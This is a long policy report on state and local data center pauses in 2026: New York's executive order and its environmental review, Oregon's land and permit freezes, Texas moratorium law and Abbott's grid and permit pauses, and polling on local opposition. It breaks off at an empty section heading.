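The state and local pauses apply independently. Massena's town board removed a local obstacle to a 400 MW project when it voted down a moratorium in September, but the state freeze still applies unless the project's DEC applications were already complete or the project needs no DEC applications. Lysander's six-month moratorium was due to end in November, but the 300 MW campus proposed there is well above the threshold for the state freeze.

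Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it has no fixed end date and continues until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes an environmental impact statement on data centers. Law firms disagree about the deadline for that statement. Kosek and Lee say it is 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine and Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) find no deadline in the order. Even Kosek and Lee call the one-year figure a target, so permitting may not resume by July 2027.

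### What New York has to study

The pause ends when the department finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole class of projects instead of a single site. The statement must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must hold a public hearing and take comments before finishing it.

Hochul also ordered work on problems that an environmental review would not solve:

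- The state's economic development agency had 60 days to write a framework that towns can use to negotiate benefits such as local hiring and infrastructure.
- A working group will consider how to make those who benefit from grid upgrades pay for them.
- The Department of Public Service will consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which could require data centers to pay for equipment in advance and contribute to an insurance pool.
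- DEC will assess whether it needs new rules on data centers' water demand, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

The insurance pool could make up for the limits of the deposits utilities already require by spreading the cost of one bankruptcy across the whole industry.

The main dispute since the summer has been about what the environmental review should cover. The Public Service Commission issued a draft scope on September 17. It includes water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. But the state is conducting the review within an existing proceeding on how large customers connect to the grid. Twenty-four groups, including the environmental law organization Earthjustice, argued in a letter described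 in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) that the draft mainly considers the effects of changing the connection rules. They want the state to study the effects of the data centers themselves, with defined roles for the Department of Environmental Conservation and the health department.

The groups have a good point, because the utility regulator has little expertise in noise or water pollution. But a broader review would probably take longer, and the permits stay frozen until it ends. This gives developers a reason to prefer a narrow study and opponents of data centers a reason to keep adding subjects.

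Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 colleagues also objected to the process, asking for a longer comment period and hearings across the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). On November 16, Earthjustice requested a second technical conference, on renewable power. Speakers at the first, on October 28, had assumed that fossil fuels would supply the data centers until 2035–2040, according to the group's announcement, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (readMedia, 2026).

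### How the order differs from the legislature's bill

New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would stop certain permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for a year.

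Hochul was skeptical at first. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* quotes her telling reporters, "This is a local decision for municipalities." Kosek and Lee report that her office called the bill complex and said it needed more work, and she issued the order instead.

The bill has a lower threshold than the order, but it would exempt data centers already under construction when it takes effect, including some that the order freezes. The order has no such exemption. Whether it freezes a project depends on whether DEC had declared the application complete. The table shows how the bill and the order would treat hypothetical projects.

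| Project | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| New 30 MW data center, no permits yet | Not covered | Paused |
| 100 MW site, state applications complete before July 14, no construction yet | Can proceed | Paused |
| 100 MW site under construction, application for a new state permit incomplete | Paused | Exempt |
| Expansion of Empire AI | Exempt | Exempt |

The order favors developers who finished their paperwork early, while the bill favors those who started building early, as the second and third projects show. The bill's rule is closer to the usual idea of a vested right.

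The bill would also create permanent rules. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles welcomes the order but notes that it only asks officials to consider ways to protect ratepayers. The bill would require a separate rate class, so that data centers pay the electricity, drinking water and wastewater costs they create. It would also add electronic waste, farmland and public health to the environmental review. Burns (2026) writes in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that the bill might affect existing sites with water-intensive cooling. Some obligations would start at 5 MW, a tenth of the order's threshold.

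Hochul had not acted on the bill by early September, when *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it among the most important of the more than 750 bills the legislature had passed. She plans separate legislation for the 2027 session on tax incentives and on who pays for infrastructure.

### The response in New York

New York had few data centers when Hochul signed the order, Izaguirre (2026) reported in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*. But demand for grid connections was growing quickly. As of May, requests to connect data centers to the state's grid totaled nearly 12 GW, as much as 9.6 million households use, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025.

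The $10 billion of halted development in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) is far less than the cost of 12 GW of AI data centers, which would be at least $420 billion at $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. The $10 billion probably refers to a few well-advanced projects, while many of the grid requests may never lead to construction.

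Hochul defended the pause by saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Industry lawyers have focused on whether the governor had the authority to order it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer could argue in court that the order exceeds the governor's powers, or that it creates new regulatory requirements without formal rulemaking. A developer could also argue that companies that have already invested heavily have vested rights, or that two similar projects may be treated differently only because DEC finished checking one application sooner. In July, the firm was unsure whether anyone would sue.

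A developer considering a lawsuit has to weigh its cost against a pause that may end within months. Some companies are preparing their projects in the meantime. TeraWulf scheduled a December 1 open house on the data center it wants to build in Lansing, New York, while the state's review was still under way, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026). The next deadline is February 12, 2027, when the Department of Public Service must publish a white paper with a full proposal for connecting large customers to the grid.

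### Oregon's freeze, from state land to pollution permits

Kotek's first step, in the summer, was to end a contract to sell about 32 acres of state land in Salem for a proposed data center. In an August statement from the Oregon Governor's Office, she said that "local governments are doing the right thing in calling for a pause". In late July, Hillsboro had become the first Oregon city to approve a pause.

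On September 8, Kotek extended the Salem decision statewide, requiring agencies to stop work until July 1, 2027, on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state land for data centers, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. Protesters at a rally outside the Capitol that day wanted a broader moratorium. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," Kotek replied, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She also called on the legislature to do more in 2027.

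The land freeze had little practical effect. Most of the state's largest data centers are in Morrow and Umatilla counties, in eastern Oregon. Morrow County's planner, Tamra Mabbott, did not think any of the projects planned there involved state land, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Kotek's office later said no state agency was considering a data center on state property.

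The October 9 directive is much stronger. According to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), it directs the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality not to issue air or water pollution permits before July 2027 to companies that want to build or enlarge a data center. The department must also stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their own wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Otherwise, a company that uses a public treatment plant could have expanded under the city's permit.

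Wastewater is a particular concern in Morrow County, where nitrates contaminate the groundwater. Former county commissioner Jim Doherty worries that Amazon's water use makes the contamination worse by concentrating the nitrates. Evaporative cooling can do this because the nitrates stay behind when the water evaporates.

Kotek did not announce the directive. It became public when Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit that wants a three-year statewide moratorium, shared the letter on October 13, the day of the final debate in the governor's race. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports that Christine Drazan, Kotek's opponent, had repeatedly attacked her for having supported data center tax breaks.

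Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman, in Morrow County, is the project most clearly at risk. Its air permit was still under review in October, and about 700 people had signed a petition for a hearing on it. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, halt billions of dollars in investment and reduce an important source of local revenue. Kellogg also said Kotek had acted "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement".

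Amazon's complaint about the process is reasonable, because Kotek's advisory committee had held seven meetings and was still taking public comments when she ordered the freeze. But if the department had approved the Boardman permit while legislators were preparing new rules, those rules might not have applied to the project. Towns give the same reason for adopting a moratorium before they rewrite their zoning.

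### What Oregon's advisers found

Kotek convened the committee in January to recommend how Oregon should regulate data centers. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* lists seven members, including the chair of the Umatilla County commission, two university teachers and an investor. It lists none of them with a title at a data center company. Newsberg (2026) reported that in August the advisers favored more transparency and closer cooperation between state and local governments but did not call for a moratorium.

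Oregon's Data Center Advisory Committee was supposed to weigh the costs and benefits of data centers in the state. Its first report, in September, instead contained 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions", according to *Nine months in, Kotek’s Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions* (Baumhardt, 2026). The report disappointed people who expected a verdict. The final report was due in October and reached the governor on December 2.

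It is more definite. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026) lists four main recommendations:

- ban nondisclosure agreements for data center projects
- protect prime farmland
- require 100% clean energy
- cut property tax breaks in half.

The committee also wants detailed reporting on water use and a new state office to oversee the industry, according to *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (The Portland Focal, 2026). *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (McNamara, 2026) likewise emphasizes the tax breaks and the secrecy over resource use.

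The tax recommendation involves the most money. Data centers received more than $450 million in Oregon tax breaks last year, so halving them would bring in about $225 million a year if companies built just as much. Oregon has no sales tax, so it cannot offer the sales tax exemption most other states use to attract data centers. It therefore relies more on property tax breaks, and cutting them could affect where companies build more than a similar cut would elsewhere. Kotek signed a bill earlier this year pausing state tax breaks for data centers, so legislators already have to decide what should follow.

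The clean energy requirement could be harder to meet. Data centers use about a quarter of Oregon's electricity, and new wind and solar farms often need new transmission lines, which take years to build.

The permit freeze expires around the end of June. If legislators pass nothing by then, the Department of Environmental Quality can resume issuing permits under the existing rules, unless the governor extends the freeze.

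### What a governor can stop without a new law

A governor's strongest tool is control over the agencies that issue environmental permits, because a freeze at one agency can delay projects across the state. A freeze takes effect immediately and does not require a vote. Control over state land is a much weaker tool, as Oregon found, because developers can usually buy private land instead. Governors can also withhold some tax incentives, as those in Ohio and Illinois did.

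New York's permit freeze exempts pending applications that DEC had already declared complete. Oregon's directive covers approvals of new permits generally, so it could stop Amazon's project in Boardman late in its review. Neither freeze closes existing data centers.

Both governors left zoning and building permits to local governments, which can still refuse a project after the state's pause ends. Utilities and their regulators still handle grid connections and electricity rates, although Hochul asked state officials to propose changes to both. New taxes, a separate statutory rate class and a general ban on nondisclosure agreements would require legislation. In Texas, the governor's August directive works through grid connections instead of pollution permits.

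Executive action is also easier to challenge or reverse than a law. Kotek had repeatedly said that she lacked the power to order a statewide moratorium, but a month after the land freeze she paused permits, with much the same result. A developer could argue that she did indirectly what she had said the law did not allow. The state could answer that the pause is temporary, covers only certain permits and gives legislators time to act. Even if the permit pause survives in court, a governor can end it with another letter.

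### Other states

Legislators nationwide filed more than 300 data center bills in 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*, but few proposed a statewide moratorium, and those have mostly failed. Maine came closest to having the first one when its legislature passed a temporary ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a data center already under contract, according to Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*. North Carolina's bill for a two-year pause did not get out of committee.

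In October, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to a story linked in DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. The moratorium would have far more impact than New York's freeze because Virginia has many more data centers and some of its counties depend on them for revenue.

Pennsylvania still lets developers apply for permits instead of imposing a pause, but Governor Josh Shapiro wants them to meet state standards and win the agreement of the community where they build. In August, Shapiro banned nondisclosure agreements at state agencies, which supports this approach because residents cannot meaningfully consent to a project whose terms are secret. Unlike a freeze, the policy lets well-planned projects go ahead without waiting for a statewide study. It also leaves more work to local officials, who may have only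 a small planning staff to assess a large developer's promises about power and water.

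## City moratoriums and state pauses in Texas

Texas cities can keep data centers out through zoning, but counties mostly cannot. State law makes city moratoriums slow to adopt and limits how long they last. The state's pauses affected many more projects. Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid approvals for data centers on August 3, 2026, and environmental permits on September 21. The permit freeze ended in mid-November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the legislature acts. The grid approvals depend on an audit, and the grid operator plans to file its report on December 10.

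### Cities, counties and the power to refuse

A Texas city council can refuse to rezone land for a data center or remove data centers from the permitted uses, as San Marcos did in June. Counties generally have no zoning power, and Hill County dropped its moratorium after a developer sued. Local control is therefore weakest in rural areas, where the largest campuses can find enough land.

A county can still bargain, for example by offering a tax abatement in return for limits on noise or water use. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, asked a state House committee in August to give counties more authority so that they no longer need development agreements or financial incentives as leverage. Bargaining works only if the developer wants something from the county, and a company that can afford the full tax bill has little reason to accept conditions.

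### How state law limits a city moratorium

The Texas Legislature regulates city moratoriums in chapter 212 of the Local Government Code. A city must hold two public hearings at least 30 days apart and publish notice of each at least 30 days beforehand. The council must then read the ordinance twice, at least 28 days apart, and three quarters of all its members must vote for it on the final reading. The table shows the fastest possible timetable for a city that published notice of both hearings on August 3, 2026.

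| Step | Legal requirement | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing | 30 days after notice | September 2 |
| Second hearing | 30 days after the first | October 2 |
| First reading | Within 12 days of the second hearing | October 2 |
| Final reading and vote | 28 days after the first reading | October 30 |
| Expiry without an extension | 90 days after adoption | January 28, 2027 |
| Expiry with the longest extension | 180 days after adoption | April 28, 2027 |

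The city therefore needs at least 88 days to adopt a 90-day pause. To extend it, the council must hold another hearing, describe its progress and present evidence that it will solve the problem within the extra time. After the pause expires, the city must wait two years before adopting another one for the same harm, type of property or area.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559* abolished the temporary moratorium from September 2025 and lengthened the procedure for adopting a moratorium. Previously, a temporary moratorium took effect on the fifth business day after the city published its notice, and the two readings could be four days apart. The bill passed the House by 127 to 17 and the Senate by 26 to 5.

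The change matters most for projects that are close to applying. Developers now have almost three months' warning, and a moratorium cannot delay a zoning application filed before it takes effect. It also cannot affect a project already in progress under chapter 245, the state's vested rights law. Developers who watch the public notices can therefore avoid most city moratoriums by filing early.

A city must also justify its pause in writing. One permitted reason is a shortage of essential public facilities, which the code defines as water, sewers, storm drains and streets. The definition excludes electricity, so a city worried about the grid would need another reason. A city can also pause a specific type of commercial development if it shows that its existing rules do not protect public health, safety or welfare. This is probably the easiest option for a city whose zoning code has no rules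 on data centers.

A developer may still ask for a waiver by offering to pay for the missing public facilities or by claiming a right under a development agreement. The council must vote on the request within 10 days. It can refuse, but an offer to pay for a new water main is harder to turn down if a water shortage prompted the pause.

These limits apply to moratoriums that affect only residential property, commercial property or both. The code's definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industry, so a city that allows data centers only in heavy industrial districts could argue that it may pause them for longer than 180 days. That argument is less certain for a citywide pause, because a developer could reply that a city should not escape the limits on commercial land by adding a few industrial parcels.

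Developers can fairly say that the limits protect them from a pause that a council keeps renewing. But a Texas city gets at most 180 days, and Charlotte, North Carolina, found 150 days too short to rewrite its rules.

Fort Worth and Denton considered pauses in August, and Fort Worth's council voted unanimously. A unanimous vote meets the three-quarters requirement but does not shorten the timetable. If the cities published their first notices in August and followed chapter 212, the earliest they could adopt a moratorium would be October 30, or November 27 if the notice appeared on August 31. A moratorium adopted that early would expire between late April and late May 2027, even with the longest extension.

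Other Texas municipalities had already adopted moratoriums and faced lawsuits over them, according to Government Technology. A permanent zoning change may be easier to pass than a temporary moratorium. San Marcos passed its permanent ban by a single vote, while a moratorium under chapter 212 would have needed six of seven votes.

### Abbott's August directive

Governor Abbott had courted the industry for years. He signed the 2015 law that created the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" at an event for a $40 billion Google investment (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). By summer 2026, rural communities were objecting to projects that could strain the grid and local water supplies.

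Abbott changed his position in June. On June 10, he told state energy officials to take up rules that would protect Texans from higher electricity bills, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax break.

The August 3 directive went to ERCOT and to the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates electricity in the state. It told them to audit every data center advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process before any more could move forward. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW of new power, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of them were for data centers. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each developer has to disclose:

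- tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects
- yearly and peak electricity use, and any on-site power
- yearly and peak water use, water sources and cooling technology
- measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls the project.

ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that does not meet the requirements it and the PUC set. But the directive sets no limits on water use, noise or power demand. Unless the agencies add limits, a developer could meet the requirements by giving complete answers, however much water the project needs.

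The agencies' authority to add them may also be disputed. Industry groups have questioned how far state law lets regulators control large electricity customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*. That dispute concerned technical standards for connecting to the grid. A developer would have a stronger argument against a rule on setbacks or traffic, which have little to do with grid reliability.

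### The missing water data

Abbott's best argument for the audit was that the state had already asked for much of this information and not received it. In April, the PUC and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, sent data center companies a voluntary survey on their water use. Only 28 of the 377 companies they notified, or about 7%, responded. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the governor cited the low response rate as a reason for the audit.

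The audit gave companies a much stronger reason to answer, because a developer that refused could lose its connection. In September, ERCOT prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It published the questions on September 18 and was also checking whether the projects were ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*).

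The readiness check could be as useful as the survey, because planners can learn little from the size of ERCOT's queue until someone removes the speculative projects. Chad Seely, ERCOT's senior vice president for regulatory policy, told the PUC that ERCOT had already planned a similar check over the following months but moved it forward at Abbott's request, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Developers would therefore have had to wait for some of this work even without the pause.

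### What the grid pause stopped

The pause immediately disrupted Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study large customers' requests as a group instead of one at a time. ERCOT had planned to tell data centers by August 7 whether they qualified, and by spring 2027 how much power they would get. *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit; ERCOT Pauses Interconnection Process* (Thornton and Warner, 2026) reports that ERCOT announced on August 3 that it would miss the deadline and ask the PUC for an exception.

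About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). This is far fewer than the more than 1,800 projects in ERCOT's queue. Many of those are at an early stage, and a delay of a few months matters little to a developer who has not chosen a site. The 300 figure is much closer to the Texas Tribune's earlier count of at least 248 planned data centers in the state.

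A missing Batch Zero notice can delay several other decisions for a project that is ready to build. A lender may not finance a campus that has no expected date for power, and the developer may not want to order transformers without financing. Thornton and Warner, who advise developers at the law firm Holland & Knight, warned clients not to expect a predictable timeline. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

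Many other projects are not subject to the August pause. It does not affect data centers that are already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. A campus that generates all its own power does not need ERCOT's approval, and neither does one in El Paso or the parts of the Panhandle and East Texas that belong to other grids. The pause probably also does not apply to a data center small enough to connect through its local utility without an ERCOT study.

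The directive also did not restrict planning, land purchases or most construction. A developer could keep preparing a site during the audit but risked having no power for it later.

Critics in both parties thought the directive was too weak. Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a Republican like Abbott, said it lacked force. Hinojosa, then the Democratic challenger, said the pause "could be for one day" (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen called it "another Band-Aid", and the group testified later that month that Texas had no moratorium.

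The directive had no minimum length and created no permanent protection, as critics said, but missing the Batch Zero deadline still hurt developers. At the PUC meeting on August 20, officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, and ERCOT said it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

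Three days before the directive, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state Senator Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, urged the PUC to reject applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage power lines, which could supply data centers as well as oil and gas operations. Without new lines, some data centers that pass the audit could still wait years for power.

### The environmental permit freeze

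On September 21, Governor Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the Water Development Board finished their reviews. In *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, Cobler (2026) described the order as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

TCEQ's permits cover many parts of a data center. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose 2026), a presentation for opponents of data centers, lists diesel generators, gas turbines, cooling systems, wastewater, water rights and fuel storage among the things the agency regulates. TCEQ also handles stormwater permits for construction sites, which limit the mud and debris that rain washes off cleared land. A developer may need a stormwater permit long before the site needs electricity.

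The air permits mattered most to developers who planned their own gas power. On-site power had been the obvious way around the August pause, because a company with enough turbines could open without waiting for ERCOT. The September order blocked this too, because turbines need an air permit. In SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a prolonged TCEQ freeze the biggest risk to the firm's forecast of US data center construction.

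Project Matador, an AI campus that the company Fermi is planning near Amarillo, depends heavily on TCEQ because it would have its own power plants. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that the agency approved three air permits for the project after denying residents' requests to challenge them. Amarillo is outside ERCOT's territory. The August directive would have changed little for a similar project still without its permits, but the September order could have stopped construction of the power plants.

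The table shows how the two pauses applied to hypothetical projects.

| Project | Grid pause, from August 3 | TCEQ freeze, September 21 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW site awaiting ERCOT approval and an air permit | Stopped | Stopped |
| 300 MW site with its own gas plant, no grid connection and no air permit | Not covered | Stopped |
| 300 MW site on another grid, awaiting an air permit for backup generators | Not covered | Stopped |
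| Site under construction with its connection approved and all permits issued | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 300 MW site awaiting ERCOT approval, with all its environmental permits | Stopped | Not covered |

TCEQ applied the freeze less strictly than Abbott's wording suggested. Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance found 35 permitting actions for data centers in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The agency replied that it was complying with the directive (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

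The disagreement may come partly from what counts as issuing a permit. For routine work, a builder often files a notice promising to follow a general permit the state has already written, and no official makes an individual decision. TCEQ could then say that it issued nothing, even though the builder can start work.

After the groups published their findings, TCEQ temporarily shut down its online application system and suspended stormwater notices for data center construction. Its handling of air emissions certifications appeared unchanged (Larned 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*). The freeze was therefore probably strictest for new construction sites in its last three or four weeks.

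### Hinojosa's election and the end of the freeze

Abbott led Hinojosa by only one percentage point in a Fox News poll from late July, although Democrats had not won a Texas governor's race in more than 35 years. Webb reported that Abbott had lost support over data centers and the high-voltage lines planned through rural areas. Hinojosa won on November 3. The poll and the result do not show how many votes data centers changed.

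Both candidates had promised stricter rules and wanted to end the tax break. They disagreed mainly about whether projects should wait for new laws. Abbott tied the pauses to reviews by state agencies. Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature passes "real protections so Texans can have a seat at the table" (Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). According to Barkin and colleagues, these protections would include a voice for communities and safeguards for household electricity bills.

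Hinojosa's campaign had called a temporary moratorium "a scam" on its website and predicted that Abbott would lift it on November 4. Abbott's office notified TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers might affect nearby communities. TCEQ had resumed issuing permits by November 16, eight weeks after the freeze began.

The prediction was wrong by only nine days. Abbott's office had a procedural reason to end the freeze, since the surveys were complete, but ERCOT's report was not due for almost another four weeks. The order required the reviews to be finished, so ending the freeze before ERCOT reported was a generous reading of it.

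The November notice reopened only environmental permitting. Developers with on-site power could again apply for air permits and build without connecting to the ERCOT grid, but those who needed the grid still had to wait for the audit.

### When grid approvals could resume

ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10. Barkin and colleagues point out that the report does not by itself restart approvals, because officials must still decide how to act on it. ERCOT also needs a new schedule for Batch Zero, and each project still has to qualify. The first allocations of power, originally due by spring 2027, could therefore come later even if the pause ends in December.

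| Date | Event | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2026 | ERCOT's target for its report | Abbott could let grid approvals resume |
| January 12, 2027 | Legislature convenes | Members can begin work on new rules |
| About January 19 | Hinojosa takes office | A new pause on permits or grid approvals becomes possible |
| May 31 | Regular session ends | Last day to pass a law without a special session |
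| About September 1 | Most new laws take effect | Developers can apply under the new rules |

If Abbott ends the grid pause soon after the report, it will have lasted a little over four months. If approvals stay on hold through the legislative session, it will last about ten months, and if they wait for new laws to take effect, about 13. The legislature could shorten that wait, because a bill that passes both chambers by a two-thirds vote can take effect immediately.

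Abbott remains governor for about 40 days after ERCOT's target date, which is long enough to restart the process but probably not to complete many approvals. Hinojosa could then stop it again. Two reversals in two months would be worse for developers than a longer pause with a known end date, because developers could not safely arrange loans or order equipment between the two.

Some developers may hurry to get TCEQ air permits in the roughly nine weeks between the end of the freeze and Hinojosa's inauguration, because a new freeze on issuing permits would not cancel those already granted. If Hinojosa imposed a freeze at the inauguration and kept it until the end of the session, it would last a little over four months, about twice as long as Abbott's.

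A new governor may also find it harder to get the agencies to cooperate. Abbott appointed the commissioners who lead TCEQ and the PUC, and their terms are staggered, so Hinojosa cannot replace them all in January. The commissioners followed Abbott's letters, but those who disagreed with the new governor might be reluctant to defend a long freeze. Developers could challenge such a freeze if it had no basis in statute.

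A law would settle more than another pause because the legislature could give counties authority over data centers, repeal the sales tax exemption and decide what ERCOT may demand of large customers. It already regulates those customers through Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025. According to the law firm Troutman, the law requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose information and reduce their use when the grid is short of power. The legislature could also give cities more time for moratoriums, but that would mean reversing part of H.B. 2559, which passed with large majorities less than two years earlier.

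## Public opinion, party politics and the federal government

Most Americans oppose a new data center near their home, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some local officials also lost their seats over the issue, but it probably did not decide control of Congress. President Donald Trump still wants faster construction, but he cannot override local zoning by executive order, and neither party will have enough votes in the new Congress to impose its own policy.

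### What the polls asked

The most widely quoted figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which reported that 71% of respondents opposed the construction of AI data centers in their local area. In the survey, conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% were strongly in favor. Gallup modeled the wording on its question about local nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed in the same survey. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

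News reports also cite Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (March 2026). In January, Pew asked 8,512 adults whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for five things, but did not ask whether they would accept a data center nearby. Far more people answered "bad" than "good" for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life nearby (30% to 6%). More people answered "good" than "bad" for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

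These percentages are shares of all adults, including the quarter who had never heard of data centers and were not asked the question. Detailed results from the Pew Research Center (2026) show that, among adults who had heard of data centers, 53% thought they were bad for the environment and 50% thought they were bad for energy costs.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 61% of respondents opposed new data centers in their area between mid-June and mid-July, up from 49% on the same question in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%. The headline of Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers* is mistaken, because Pew had never asked about data centers before.

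Gallup and Annenberg got very different results in March, probably because Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose a data center. A quarter of its respondents chose that answer in the summer. The difference between the 71% opposition in Gallup's poll and the 61% in Annenberg's later one is therefore not evidence that opposition has weakened.

Opposition was 65% in two other surveys. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* had more than 3,200 respondents. University of Massachusetts (UMass) researchers polled 1,000 adults in August and describe the poll in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The table compares the three polls with party figures.

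| Poll | Dates (2026) | All opposed | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 71% | 56% strongly | 48% strongly | 39% strongly |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| UMass | August | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |

The Republican majorities in the Annenberg and UMass polls are within the margin of error. But Gallup also found majorities against a local data center in every party group, so Republican opposition is unlikely to be the result of sampling error. Democrats are more strongly opposed.

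Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between cities and rural areas. Opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), where early local restrictions were concentrated, than in the East (68%) or the West (63%).

### Opposition to a nearby site and opposition to AI

Opposition to data centers is largely separate from opposition to AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but views of AI hardly changed. The share of people who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years went from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer, which was not a statistically significant change.

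Heavy users of AI are more optimistic about it than nonusers but nearly as likely to oppose a data center in their area. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center. A campaign to make AI more popular might therefore do little to help a developer win approval for rezoning.

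Opponents of data centers mostly object to the buildings and the resources they use. In a follow-up Gallup survey in April, half of opponents mentioned excessive resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers.

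Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue, although a finished data center needs few workers and can pay a county a lot of tax. Developers who emphasize jobs are using the argument most familiar to people, but it will also disappoint people the most once construction ends.

### Who opposes data centers

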